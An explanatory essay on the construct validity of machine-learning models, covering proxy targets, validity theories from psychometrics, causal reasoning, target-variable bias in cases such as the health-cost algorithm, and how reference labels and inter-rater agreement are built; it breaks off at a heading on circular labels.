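# Construct validity of learned models: checking inferences against ground truth and telling correlation from cause

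## What validity means for a learned model

A learned model is a rule that a computer fits to recorded examples and then uses to make a prediction about each new case from the data recorded on it. Its construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading those predictions as a measure of what people want to know. Psychologists coined the term in the 1950s, when they needed a way to defend tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. Developers of learned models face the same difficulty when they want to measure illness, poverty or reasoning ability but have only records and answers to train on.

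Suppose a hospital builds a risk score to find the most gravely ill of its newly admitted patients. Severity of illness is the *construct*, the quantity the hospital wants to know. The hospital's records don't contain it, so the developers train the model on something they do contain, such as whether the patient moved to intensive care within 48 hours. That is the *target variable*, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. It is also a *proxy*, an imperfect stand-in for the construct. Some very ill patients refuse intensive care, some die on the ward first, and doctors transfer fewer people when the unit is full. To test the model, the developers compare its output with the recorded transfers of other patients. Those records are the *reference labels*, the values that the developers treat as true when they score the model. Machine learning practitioners call them "ground truth",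 which is misleading here because they record transfers rather than severity of illness.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes constructs from criteria, which can be measured directly. "The score predicts transfers" is a claim about a criterion, while "the score finds the sickest patients" is a claim about a construct. The second claim needs more evidence because it goes further beyond what was measured.

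### Agreement with the labels

Say the developers set aside 1,000 patients, of whom 50 went to intensive care. They pick a threshold, and the score flags 135 patients, including 40 of the 50. *Sensitivity* is the share of positive cases that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of negative cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are positive, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. It depends heavily on how common the outcome is. In a hospital where 200 patients in 1,000 went to intensive care, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 160 correct flags and 80 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 67%.

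The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The 50 transferred patients and the 950 others form 47,500 pairs, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the transferred patient has the higher score. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it would not change if a programming error halved every predicted risk, but doctors would read "10%" beside patients whose risk was 20%.

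"Truly positive", in all of these measures, means positive according to the reference label.

To get from the 1,000 patients to patients in general takes a statistical argument, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, lay out for machine-learning benchmarks (shared tests on which developers rank their models). Take a model $f$, evaluation data $D_e$ with features $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, and a metric $\ell$ that assigns an error to each prediction. The *empirical error* is the average over the cases in hand:

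$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the hospital's empirical error is (10 + 95)/1,000, or 0.105. (A score that never flagged anybody would do better on this metric, at 0.05, so a good deal hangs on the choice of $\ell$.) The *expected error* is the average over the whole distribution that the patients come from, or what the hospital would find if it could test the model on an unlimited number of them:

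$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

The first estimates the second under three conditions:

1. The evaluation data are independent of the model. The developers may not train on them, for instance.
2. The evaluation cases are independent draws from one identical distribution.
3. There are enough of them for the average to settle near its expected value.

When all three conditions hold, the law of large numbers makes the measured error likely to be close to the true error. In a hospital, each condition can fail without anyone noticing. If the same patient is admitted twice, with one admission in the training data and the other in the test data, the first condition may not hold. If every test patient was admitted during one winter, the test only measures how the model performs in winter. With 1,000 test patients, the estimate of overall error is accurate to within about two percentage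 points, but the estimate of sensitivity is based on only 50 of them and could easily be off by eleven points.

Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. Developers who adjust their model after seeing the test results do not always ruin the estimate, though they may need many more cases to get the same guarantee. Small departures from the conditions can still make a large difference. In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, following the original collection method. Existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, although their ranking held. Newer models had smaller drops, the opposite of what one would expect if years of tuning to the old test were the cause, so Recht and colleagues blamed subtle differences between the two rounds of collection.

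Even if the hospital meets all three conditions perfectly, neither formula includes the construct, which is whether a patient really is gravely ill. Let $C$ be that construct and $Y$ be whether the patient is transferred. The hospital wants to know $R_C(f) = P(f(X) \neq C)$, but it has an estimate of $R(f) = P(f(X) \neq Y)$. Suppose two hospitals have identical data tables, but doctors at the first transfer the sickest patients, while doctors at the second transfer the patients with the most insistent families. Every figure computed above would be the same for both hospitals, even though transfer is a measure of illness only at the first.

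One can put a bound on the damage. A prediction that disagrees with the illness must disagree with the label, or else the label itself disagrees with the illness, and from this it follows that

$$|R_C(f) - R(f)| \leq P(Y \neq C)$$

If transfers do not match severity for 8% of patients, a model with a 10.5% error rate against the label could have an error rate against the illness anywhere from 2.5% to 18.5%. More test patients would not narrow that range. The hospital also cannot get the 8% from its test data, because the data do not include $C$.

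A held-out test supports a claim about the label, and any claim beyond that needs more assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where the measurements $M(F)$ on a set of models $F$, together with assumptions $A$, yield the inference $I$. Psychologists have argued for seventy years about which assumptions belong in $A$.

### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, started with qualities that no available criterion fully captures. They held that explaining what such a quality, or construct, is means stating the laws in which it occurs, and they called the interlocking system of these laws a *nomological network*. The laws may be statistical, and they can link observable quantities to each other, constructs to observables, or constructs to other constructs, as long as some of them involve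 observables. A test measures the construct to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts.

Their example is a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat when someone tells him he has failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further findings favor anxiety. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the student's tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which ambition should track. The correlations with tenseness and the anxiety scale are evidence of *convergent validity*, which is agreement between a measure and other measures of the same construct. The weak correlations with social class and vocational aims are evidence of *discriminant validity*, which means that the measure does not pick up constructs it should leave out.

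On this account, the hospital would have to write down how severity of illness should relate to facts the model does not take as inputs, and then check whether the scores relate to those facts in the same way. Patients with high scores should be more likely to die within the month. Scores should fall as treatment works, and they should not depend on the day of the week or the number of free beds.

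A perfect match with the labels would count against the score. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a scale of attitudes to the church, which should separate churchgoers from other people only roughly, because attendance and attitude are different things. Similarly, a score that reproduced every transfer would also reflect bed shortages. A measure can also become a better standard than the labels it was first checked against. People first had reason to trust thermometers because mercury rose when things felt hotter, and thermometers have since replaced touch as the standard. If patients with high scores who stayed on the ward died as often as those who went to intensive care, the hospital would have some reason to trust the score over the label.

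When a prediction fails, the failure alone does not show whether the fault lies in the test, the measure it was correlated with, or the theory of the construct. The method is also laborious. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers followed the advice, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. The paper argues that researchers should therefore study the process by which the attribute affects the scores, and that it is a mistake to focus instead on the attribute's relations with other attributes.

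For the hospital, this means first defending the claim that severity exists. A patient with failing kidneys and a patient with a head injury may not share any single quantity that one has more of. The hospital must then trace how severity affects the score. If an infection raises the heart rate, and the model raises the score in response, the path is acceptable. But the model might rely on how often nurses checked the patient. Nurses check patients more often when they are worried about them, so illness does affect the score, through the nurses' suspicions. That path would disappear on a ward that checks everyone hourly, and nobody could have predicted this from the correlations in the old data.

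Messick and Kane, both of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, stopped treating validity as a property of the test. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, holds that it belongs to the meaning of the scores and to the actions people base on them. He names two ways the meaning can go wrong. In *construct underrepresentation*, the assessment is too narrow and misses part of the construct, as when a score built on heart and lung readings overlooks strokes. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, something outside the construct, such as bed supply, affects the scores. He also counts the social consequences of a test as evidence about its validity, but their cause matters. Suppose a score sends fewer nurses to one group of patients. If this happens because the hospital keeps thinner records on them, it is a defect of measurement, but if those patients really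 are less ill, any objection is one of social policy.

Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as setting out the claims based on a score as an argument, with its assumptions stated, and then judging how plausible those claims are. Others have since turned this into a four-step procedure for benchmarks. Kane also says that validating an interpretation does not validate a use that relies on it, and that bad consequences can rule out a use even when the interpretation is sound. The hospital would therefore need a separate argument for each thing it does with the score. Evidence that supports sending a senior nurse to look at flagged patients, for example, gives only a little support for sending unflagged patients home early. Validation therefore doesn't produce a single verdict of "valid", and Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and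 Use*, calls validity "a matter of degree, not all or none".

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the causal and argument-based accounts as complementary, with the first explaining what validity is and the second how anyone could know about it. That seems right for a hospital score, and a careful hospital would want all three kinds of evidence anyway. The choice of account matters more when people doubt that the construct exists.

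Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, are the obvious case. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This result would be reasonable evidence that the system can answer textbook linear algebra questions, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for using Cronbach and Meehl's account to support stronger claims like the one about reasoning. Borsboom's account would require researchers to show that reasoning exists inside the model as an attribute with effects. Work on the internal mechanisms of language models has so far mostly found narrow things, such as how a model does addition or where it represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Messick and Kane's account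 does not require this, but it offers little help in defining "reasoning", and Freiesleben notes that Kane himself uses nomological networks for theoretical constructs.

He proposes drawing the network before building any benchmark. He takes one from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning is made up of narrow tasks (continuing sequences, solving syllogisms) and is expected to relate to neighbouring abilities such as working memory. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check across many models whether that score rises with working memory and is unrelated to, say, emotional intelligence. Some studies already suggest that language models have very high reasoning scores but very low working memory, which does not fit the theory.

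Freiesleben grants the obvious objection that this is a theory of people, but replies that readers will take "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend. He therefore thinks the human network is the right place to start, open to revision. When data and network conflict, he would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. That is a sensible first step, but researchers who always blame the benchmark will never find out whether the human network fits models. His argument is strongest as a requirement that researchers commit in advance to what a reasoning score should and should not correlate with.

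### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Claims also differ in what kind of fact would make them true. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges these kinds of fact as three rungs of a ladder.

The first rung, *association*, covers questions about what to expect of one thing after observing another, such as what share of patients with a given score go to intensive care. In symbols, this is $P(Y \mid X = x)$. People have answered such questions for centuries without knowing any causes. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe how the astronomer Edmond Halley made a table of the population of Breslau by age in 1693 and used it to price life annuities. The table lists 445 people aged 40 and 436 aged 41, so Halley could estimate that a person of 40 had about a 2% chance of dying within the year without knowing the likely cause of death.

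The second rung is *intervention*, which means setting a variable to a value from outside, written $do(X = x)$. For example, what share of patients with this score would go to intensive care if the hospital gave all of them antibiotics within the hour? We can't answer this from past records of patients who got early antibiotics, because doctors give early antibiotics to the patients who look worst. Severity is a *confounder* here, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

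*Counterfactual* questions, on the third rung, are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, a patient got no antibiotics and went to intensive care. Would she have stayed on the ward if she had got them?

Expected error is on the first rung because it is an average over patients as observed, without any intervention. Borsboom's condition is on the second because it requires the score to change when the illness is changed. Cronbach and Meehl's network can include laws of either kind, and they considered a retest more powerful when it followed a deliberate experimental change than when it followed whatever happened to occur between tests. Most of the uses that concern Kane also raise second-rung questions. A hospital that sends a senior nurse to every flagged patient wants to know what effect the visit has, but its held-out test contains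 only patients whom the staff treated before the score existed.

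## State the claim and choose what the model should predict

Freiesleben and Zezulka turn Kane's argument-based approach into four steps for machine learning:

1. Define the inference, including the construct it concerns and how widely it should apply.
2. List the conditions that would make it valid.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the inference to what the evidence supports, then go through the steps again.

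Kane compares such an argument to a bridge with several spans. If one step fails, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, however strong the other steps are, so researchers should work hardest on the step they trust least.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017 sociologists held a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, to find out how well anyone could predict the lives of 15-year-olds. The data came from a survey of births in large American cities, mainly to unmarried parents. Interviewers had spoken to more than 4,200 families six times over 15 years. Entrants tried to predict up to six outcomes, such as a teenager's school grades or whether the household had suffered material hardship in the past year. The organisers scored each entry on families it had not seen:

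$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2}$$

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that guesses the training average for everybody scores 0. The best scores among the 160 submitted models were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs.

Freiesleben and Zezulka take as the intended inference that life outcomes are unpredictable, and ask what would have to be true for it to follow.

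The scores would have to hold for new families of the same kind, and they probably do, because the organisers used answers from a survey wave they had not yet published, so nobody could tune a model to them. It is much less certain which model was best, because the winner for grades changed more than half the time when researchers resampled the test families. That would matter if the claim were about the winner, but every model did badly.

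The result would also have to hold for other outcomes and other people, and the evidence for that is mixed. Researchers have had similar trouble predicting reoffending, death and long-term unemployment. But one study of people in their 40s reached 0.53 on the same metric for hourly wages, and another predicted student dropout with high accuracy. The families in the survey were also poorer than average, and 15 is a volatile age.

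Finally, the difficulty would have to lie in the teenagers' lives, and not in the models or the survey. One can split the expected squared error of a model $f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - f(X))^2] = \mathbb{E}[(f(X) - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])^2] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)]$$

The first part is the distance between the model and the best possible predictor that uses the recorded features $X$. Enough data and enough different methods should bring it close to zero. The 160 entries covered the methods of the day, but 4,242 families are not many for a dataset with 12,942 features, especially after the organisers set some aside for testing, so a good method could easily have missed a real pattern.

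The second part is the variation that remains among people with identical records. It shrinks whenever somebody records another feature that matters, so it is not a limit set by nature. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the teenagers and their families, concentrating on those whose grades the models had predicted badly. Some of the survey's answers were wrong or too coarse. The survey had also not covered some important facts, such as the strong social network outside the immediate family that helped one child do better than predicted. Other events happened after the survey, so no questionnaire could have recorded them. Only these later events support the claim that the outcomes are unpredictable, and even they show only that nobody could have predicted the outcomes that far ahead.

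Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore settle for a narrower inference. With the data researchers usually have, models can predict many life outcomes better than chance but not well, especially for young and marginalised people. Simple models with a few variables often do about as well as complex ones. This is a much weaker claim than "life outcomes are unpredictable", but it is still useful to an agency considering buying software to flag troubled teenagers.

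### Five claims and what each one costs

Most developers want to make a claim about their model, not about the limits of prediction. The hospital risk score can illustrate the usual claims.

1. **It predicts the label.** "The score predicts transfers to intensive care." A held-out test is enough, provided that it meets the sampling conditions.
2. **It measures the construct.** "The score finds the sickest patients." The hospital now also needs evidence from outside the transfer records, such as the opinion of doctors who have not seen the scores.
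3. **It works elsewhere.** "Other hospitals can use the score." This takes data from other hospitals. The label may also change its meaning on the way, since a hospital with twice as many intensive care beds will transfer milder cases. A score could go on measuring illness there while its record at predicting transfers got worse.
4. **Changing a feature changes the outcome.** "Slowing a patient's heart will keep her out of intensive care." This takes an experiment, or assumptions strong enough to replace one. An infection may be behind both the fast heart and the transfer.
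5. **Using it helps.** "Patients do better when staff act on the score." This takes a comparison of care with and without the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, also want the decision rule to reflect the costs and benefits of acting, to be fair across subgroups, and to have no worse side effects on the wider system than the alternatives.

Claims further down the list generally need more proof, but they don't depend on the ones above them. If a randomised trial found fewer deaths on wards that used the score, the fifth claim would hold at that hospital even if nobody had shown that the score measures illness. But the hospital wouldn't know why the score worked, and would have little idea whether it would work anywhere else.

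Whether a developer can get from the first claim to the second depends largely on the choice of target, which comes before any training.

### Health cost as a proxy for health need

Many American health systems use commercial software to pick patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used example that predicted how much each patient's care would cost. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the software automatically identified patients with scores at or above the 97th percentile for the programme, and flagged those between the 55th and 96th for possible enrolment with their doctor's input.

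The researchers had the patients' health histories as well as their scores, so they could compare the health of patients the algorithm rated alike. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Among those with very high scores, the Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than the White patients.

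The gap comes from using cost as the target. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Two people might have the same five chronic conditions, but one sees doctors regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicted both bills exactly would put the second person lower on the list, and testing it on more bills would only confirm that it was accurate. The researchers found the problem because they had a second measure of need that the algorithm was not trained to predict. Even that measure may understate the gap, since people who see fewer doctors also get fewer diagnoses.

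Of the patients selected for extra help, 17.7% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that remedying the disparity would raise the figure to 46.5%. The higher figure seems to come from a simulation, not from a model trained to predict illness. According to *Research Insights*, published by the American health policy foundation NIHCM, the researchers replaced patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the marginal patients were equally healthy. They explored alternative algorithms separately, so a model with a better label might select a different share of Black patients.

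The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million commercially insured patients. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the manufacturer also found an excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, totaling 48,772 conditions.

Illness would still be a proxy if the programme aimed to enrol the people it would help most. Using it assumes that the patients with the greatest needs gain the most, as lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare point out. Someone with badly managed diabetes may well gain more from extra appointments than someone who is sicker but already gets excellent care.

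### Five sources of target-variable bias

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) use *target-variable bias* to mean systematic differences between the outcome decision-makers care about, $Y^*$, and the recorded outcome a model predicts, $Y$. They identify five sources of this bias.

*Outcome measurement error* means that $Y$ is a skewed measurement of $Y^*$, as cost was of need. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives a British example. The Department for Work and Pensions wanted to flag fraudulent benefit claims, but fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish. It used any inaccuracy in a claim as the proxy outcome, and so put people who had lied together with people who had misread the form. Independent investigations later found that the error rates differed by age and disability, among other things. The label may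 not be the whole explanation, because a shortage of data on some groups could have a similar effect. Still, nobody should call the output a fraud score when honest mistakes count as positives. (Coston also offers a statistical test for catching a model that predicts the wrong thing.)

The other four sources matter only when the decision can affect the outcome.

*Intervention effects* arise when past decisions changed the recorded outcomes. Suppose a school has 100 struggling pupils, 60 of whom would fail without help. It tutors all of them and 20 fail. A model trained on these records predicts a 20% risk for such pupils, so if the school then reserves tutoring for pupils above 30%, this group will get no help. The school needed $P(\text{fail} \mid X, do(\text{no tutoring}))$, which is 0.6, but the model estimated $P(\text{fail} \mid X)$, which is 0.2. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022)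 warn of the same mistake in child welfare in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, where a model can screen out families who are likely to benefit from services.

*Selective labels*, *selection bias* and *confounding* often come together. A court can see whether a defendant gets arrested again before trial only if a judge releases him. Take 1,000 defendants:

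| | Defendants | Released | Re-arrested | Rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior conviction | 500 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Prior conviction | 500 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 10% |

The 500 people in jail have no re-arrest outcome, so the labels are selective. The judges mostly released people without convictions, which also introduces selection bias. A developer who ignored this would report a re-arrest rate of 10%, and the rate in held-out cases would match, because judges had released all of those people too.

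If the judges looked only at prior convictions and otherwise chose more or less at random, the developer can correct the estimate, because the two re-arrest rates would also apply to the people in jail. Releasing everybody would then lead to about 0.05 × 500 + 0.30 × 500 = 175 re-arrests, a rate of 17.5%.

But judges also hear things in court that never reach the file. Suppose they jailed the defendants who had threatened a witness, and those people were more likely to offend again. This confounding makes the repair fail, because the people in jail are riskier than their records suggest. Without an assumption about how the judges chose, anywhere from none to all of the 500 jailed defendants might have been re-arrested if released, so the overall rate could be anything from 5% to 55%. For defendants with prior convictions, the range is wider, from 6% to 86%, because judges released a smaller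 share of them and the records show outcomes only for people who were released.

Coston and colleagues describe a similar problem in lending, where only people who got a loan can default on it. Disparities between groups in a model's predictions looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. If the lender has recorded everything that affects both approval and default, causal inference methods can use the rejected applications to estimate the model's performance on all applicants. If it hasn't, it may still be able to compare a model with its current policy if it can find a factor that affected who got a loan but had no other connection with default.

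### Checking the target separately from the model

Guerdan and colleagues propose treating measurement and prediction as two models. Leaving out some details, the first estimates the outcome of interest from the records, including past decisions $D$, and the second predicts that estimate from what will be known about a new case:

$$\hat{Y}^* = F_m(X, D, Y), \qquad \hat{Y} = F_p(X)$$

Every developer has an $F_m$, even if they have never thought about it. Using cost as a measure of need, for example, amounts to setting $\hat{Y}^* = Y$. Held-out data can test $F_p$ but not $F_m$.

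The evidence for $F_m$ has to be indirect. One approach is to train a model on one proxy and check it against others, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared cost scores with illness. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has a tool that scores reports of child abuse by the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. A study found that children with high scores were also at greater risk of going to hospital with injuries. This is decent evidence that the score is related to harm, because hospital visits do not depend directly on a social worker's decision to remove a child. Agreement between two proxies is weaker evidence when they share a source of error, as arrests and convictions do because both depend on where the police look.

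The *Oracle Test*, which Guerdan and colleagues take from Chouldechova and others, is another check, and it needs no data. A developer imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly, then lists the worries that remain. For the health algorithm, such a model would predict every future bill correctly but still rank people who struggle to see a doctor too low. Better data or a better model would not fix this, so a team can find out early that it needs a different target.

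### How data scientists settle on a target

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, for *Measurement as Bricolage*. Most began with the data they had and adjusted the prediction target until it seemed good enough, rather than starting from a construct and designing a measure for it. They weighed validity against predictive performance, simplicity, cost, and how easily the task would transfer to another institution.

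They did this in five main ways. Some borrowed a target from an earlier project, combined several outcomes into one, swapped one outcome for another, or made small changes to a definition. Others trained on a cheap measure and checked it against a better one that few sites had.

One participant tried to measure the work ethic of new college students by predicting their school grades from their test scores and treating grades below the prediction as a sign of poor work ethic. The results roughly matched who later stayed and graduated, and in one class the students who scored low on this measure were more willing to copy homework. That is some evidence of convergent validity, but students from a school with strict grading would also score low.

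Another participant was building a model to predict diabetes complications. Heart problems were hard to predict, so the participant switched to kidney function. Predictions improved, but part of the improvement may have come from using blood and urine measures as inputs that were closely related to the definition of the kidney outcome. The participant accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a tool for use in a clinic.

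Several participants had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance. One used an AUROC of 0.7 to decide whether to continue a project. Nobody had a comparable cut-off for validity, and participants were willing to accept less of it when the stakes seemed low or a better measure would cost too much. The danger is that a team will replace a hard but relevant target with an easy one and get a higher AUROC by doing so. The study shows how this happens, but with only fifteen participants, drawn from the researchers' own professional networks, it can't establish how common the problem is.

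The philosopher Alexander Mussgnug makes a broader criticism of what he calls "predictive reframing". Researchers who want to estimate poverty from satellite images, for example, say that they are "predicting poverty" when they are trying to measure it. They then focus on how well the model reproduces an existing poverty figure and overlook whether that figure captures poverty. The interviews partly support him. Many of the projects were measurement problems, and the participants relied heavily on predictive performance. But they also worried about validity, usually without using the word. One objected that a patient might spend 12 hours in an emergency department because it was short of staff, which is a concern about discriminant validity.

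In *Burying the Lead* (2025), Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues examined ten articles about clinical models that use the text of health records. Their findings were closer to Mussgnug's picture. Where a model's target did not match the clinical goal, the developers had chosen it based on the data they could get. They justified continuing by appealing to other goals, and vague descriptions of what the model did could hide the mismatch from readers.

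Language-model benchmarks have the same weakness earlier in the process, because their builders must decide what a word such as "intelligence" means before writing any questions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, examines how builders justify the link between their questions and the ability they name. It warns that weak links can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misdirected research, and it provides a checklist for new benchmarks. If the builders leave the construct undefined, the four-step procedure stops at step one, because nobody can say which tasks the benchmark should include or what would count as evidence against it.

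### When an imperfect proxy is the only one

A developer can fairly reply that there may be no better target to choose. Nobody has a record of every crime or every neglected child, and staff will go on making decisions with or without a model. Testing schoolchildren more often would give better labels, but one of the interviewed data scientists pointed out that it would also take time from their lessons. An imperfect proxy can be good enough, depending on the use. A rough measure of reading ability may be enough to test whether a new version of a lesson helps, but not to decide who gets into university.

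The reply works only if the people who rely on the model know what it predicts. The questions that Coston and colleagues propose for deliberation before a model is built also make a good list of what to disclose:

- the outcome the developers would ask about if an oracle could tell them anything;
- the outcome they used, and how it differs;
- the groups for whom the two are most likely to diverge;
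- when the outcome becomes known, and after which decisions;
- any goal of the decision that the outcome leaves out.

In child welfare, the oracle question might be whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. An agency could use another call to its hotline as the proxy. It observes this outcome for every report, but people can call about a child who is safe, and they are more likely to call about poor families and families of colour whatever the true risk. Removal from home avoids some of the noise in the calls, but the agency normally observes it only in cases it investigates. Neither proxy is clearly better, so the agency should say which it chose and why, and label the output "risk of another call" or "risk of removal" rather than "risk of harm".

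Sometimes disclosure isn't enough. One of the data scientists built a model to find patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic, and it predicted test results well. The data scientist then realised that doctors had ordered the test only for people who already looked ill, while the clinic wanted to use the model on everybody. The team couldn't find a way around this and dropped the project.

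## Build the reference labels

Once a team has chosen a target, it needs the target's value for every case. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes four common sources of these values: direct measurement, expert judgement, agreement among a crowd, and simulation. All four involve choices that later users of the data rarely hear about.

Even direct measurement, which seems the safest option, depends on someone deciding which instrument to use, where to point it and what to count. When researchers catalogued fresh impact craters on Mars, they called a crater fresh only if they had an image of the same spot from before the impact, so a new crater in a place with no earlier image would not have qualified.

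Expert labels reflect the experts' conventions. One popular benchmark uses a field guide to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and it counts mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous. That is sensible for deciding what to eat, but a model trained on these labels partly learns which mushrooms nobody had checked. The dataset doesn't record which ones they were, so nobody can separate them from the mushrooms known to be poisonous.

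For ImageNet, about 49,000 paid workers in 167 countries checked whether a picture showed a given thing. The builders kept only the pictures on which enough workers agreed, which left the more ambiguous ones out of the test. Simulation avoids disagreement. For example, researchers have inserted artificial nodules into real lung scans, so they knew exactly where each one was. But a good score on those scans only shows that a model can find the kind of nodule the software draws.

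Even the number of categories can greatly change a model's score. Researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it got 74% right. They then grouped the same pixels into 5 broader classes and trained a new model, which got 92%. Some of that rise was inevitable, because confusing two kinds of rock no longer counts as a mistake when one broad class contains both. With only one class, accuracy would be 100%. The work was meant to help choose a rover's landing site, so the better labels are those that keep the distinctions mission planners need. If a broad class mixed firm ground with ground where a rover would get stuck, the 74% model might be more useful.

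Högberg and colleagues conclude that every ground truth is a human construction. Different people, tools or definitions would have produced different labels, so a model's reliability depends on the setting its labels came from. They want dataset builders to document their choices and, where possible, to build several sets of labels for the same task and compare the results. They argue that more data would not remove the problem, because people make choices about the extra data too.

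Some sets of labels are still better than others, and Högberg and colleagues themselves expect their advice to improve label quality. People chose the category "poisonous", but their choice doesn't affect which mushrooms kill people, so a dataset that lists death caps as edible is wrong, however carefully its builders documented it. One can judge labels by whether competent people who apply the same definition reach the same answer, and by whether the answers fit evidence that wasn't used to make them.

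### Agreement between readers

Suppose the hospital from the earlier sections gives up on transfers and asks doctors to read patients' notes and say who was gravely ill. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Write the definition down first, including the awkward cases. Does a patient who is stable on a ventilator count?
2. Have at least two doctors read the same notes, without seeing each other's answers or the model's.
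3. Measure how often they agree, allowing for luck.
4. Settle disagreements through discussion or a third reader, and rewrite the definition if the same dispute keeps coming up.
5. Keep the original answers, especially where the doctors had good reasons to differ.

For the third step, the usual statistic for two readers is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two doctors read the same 100 patients' notes and each calls five patients gravely ill, but only two patients are picked by both. The doctors agree on those two and on the 92 whom neither picked, so $p_o$ is 0.94. Since $p_e$ is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, kappa is only 0.37. If each doctor had called half the patients gravely ill, the same 94% agreement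 would give a kappa of 0.88. A team should therefore report the raw agreement and the frequency of each label along with kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with more than two readers and with missing answers, and it can treat a disagreement between "mild" and "moderate" as less serious than one between "mild" and "severe".

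High agreement does not make the labels valid, since two doctors who trained under the same professor may share the same mistake. People sometimes disagree because someone was careless, but Högberg and colleagues point out that they also disagree when a concept is ambiguous or more than one answer is correct. If six out of ten readers call a comment hostile and four call it a joke, a majority vote labels it "hostile", and a model that answers "joke" is marked wrong. If the team stores the six-to-four split, it can check whether the model is less confident about the comments that people disagree on. This costs more because it takes several readers per case, and a moderator still has to decide whether to delete the comment.

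### Sepsis and its definition

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that warns them before sepsis sets in. But sepsis has no confirmatory test, as *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* notes, and expert conferences have revised its definition several times since 1991.

The current one, Sepsis-3, describes a life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. Nobody can look that up in a database, so researchers translate it into two conditions:

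- **Organ dysfunction** means a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 using laboratory results and other measurements.
- **Suspected infection** means that doctors ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave antibiotics at around the same time.

A patient counts as septic if organ dysfunction appears between 48 hours before and 24 hours after a suspected infection. Whether an infection counts as suspected depends on what the doctors did. If nobody suspects one, the patient is never labeled septic, and any sepsis alarm from the model counts as a false positive.

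### Circular labels

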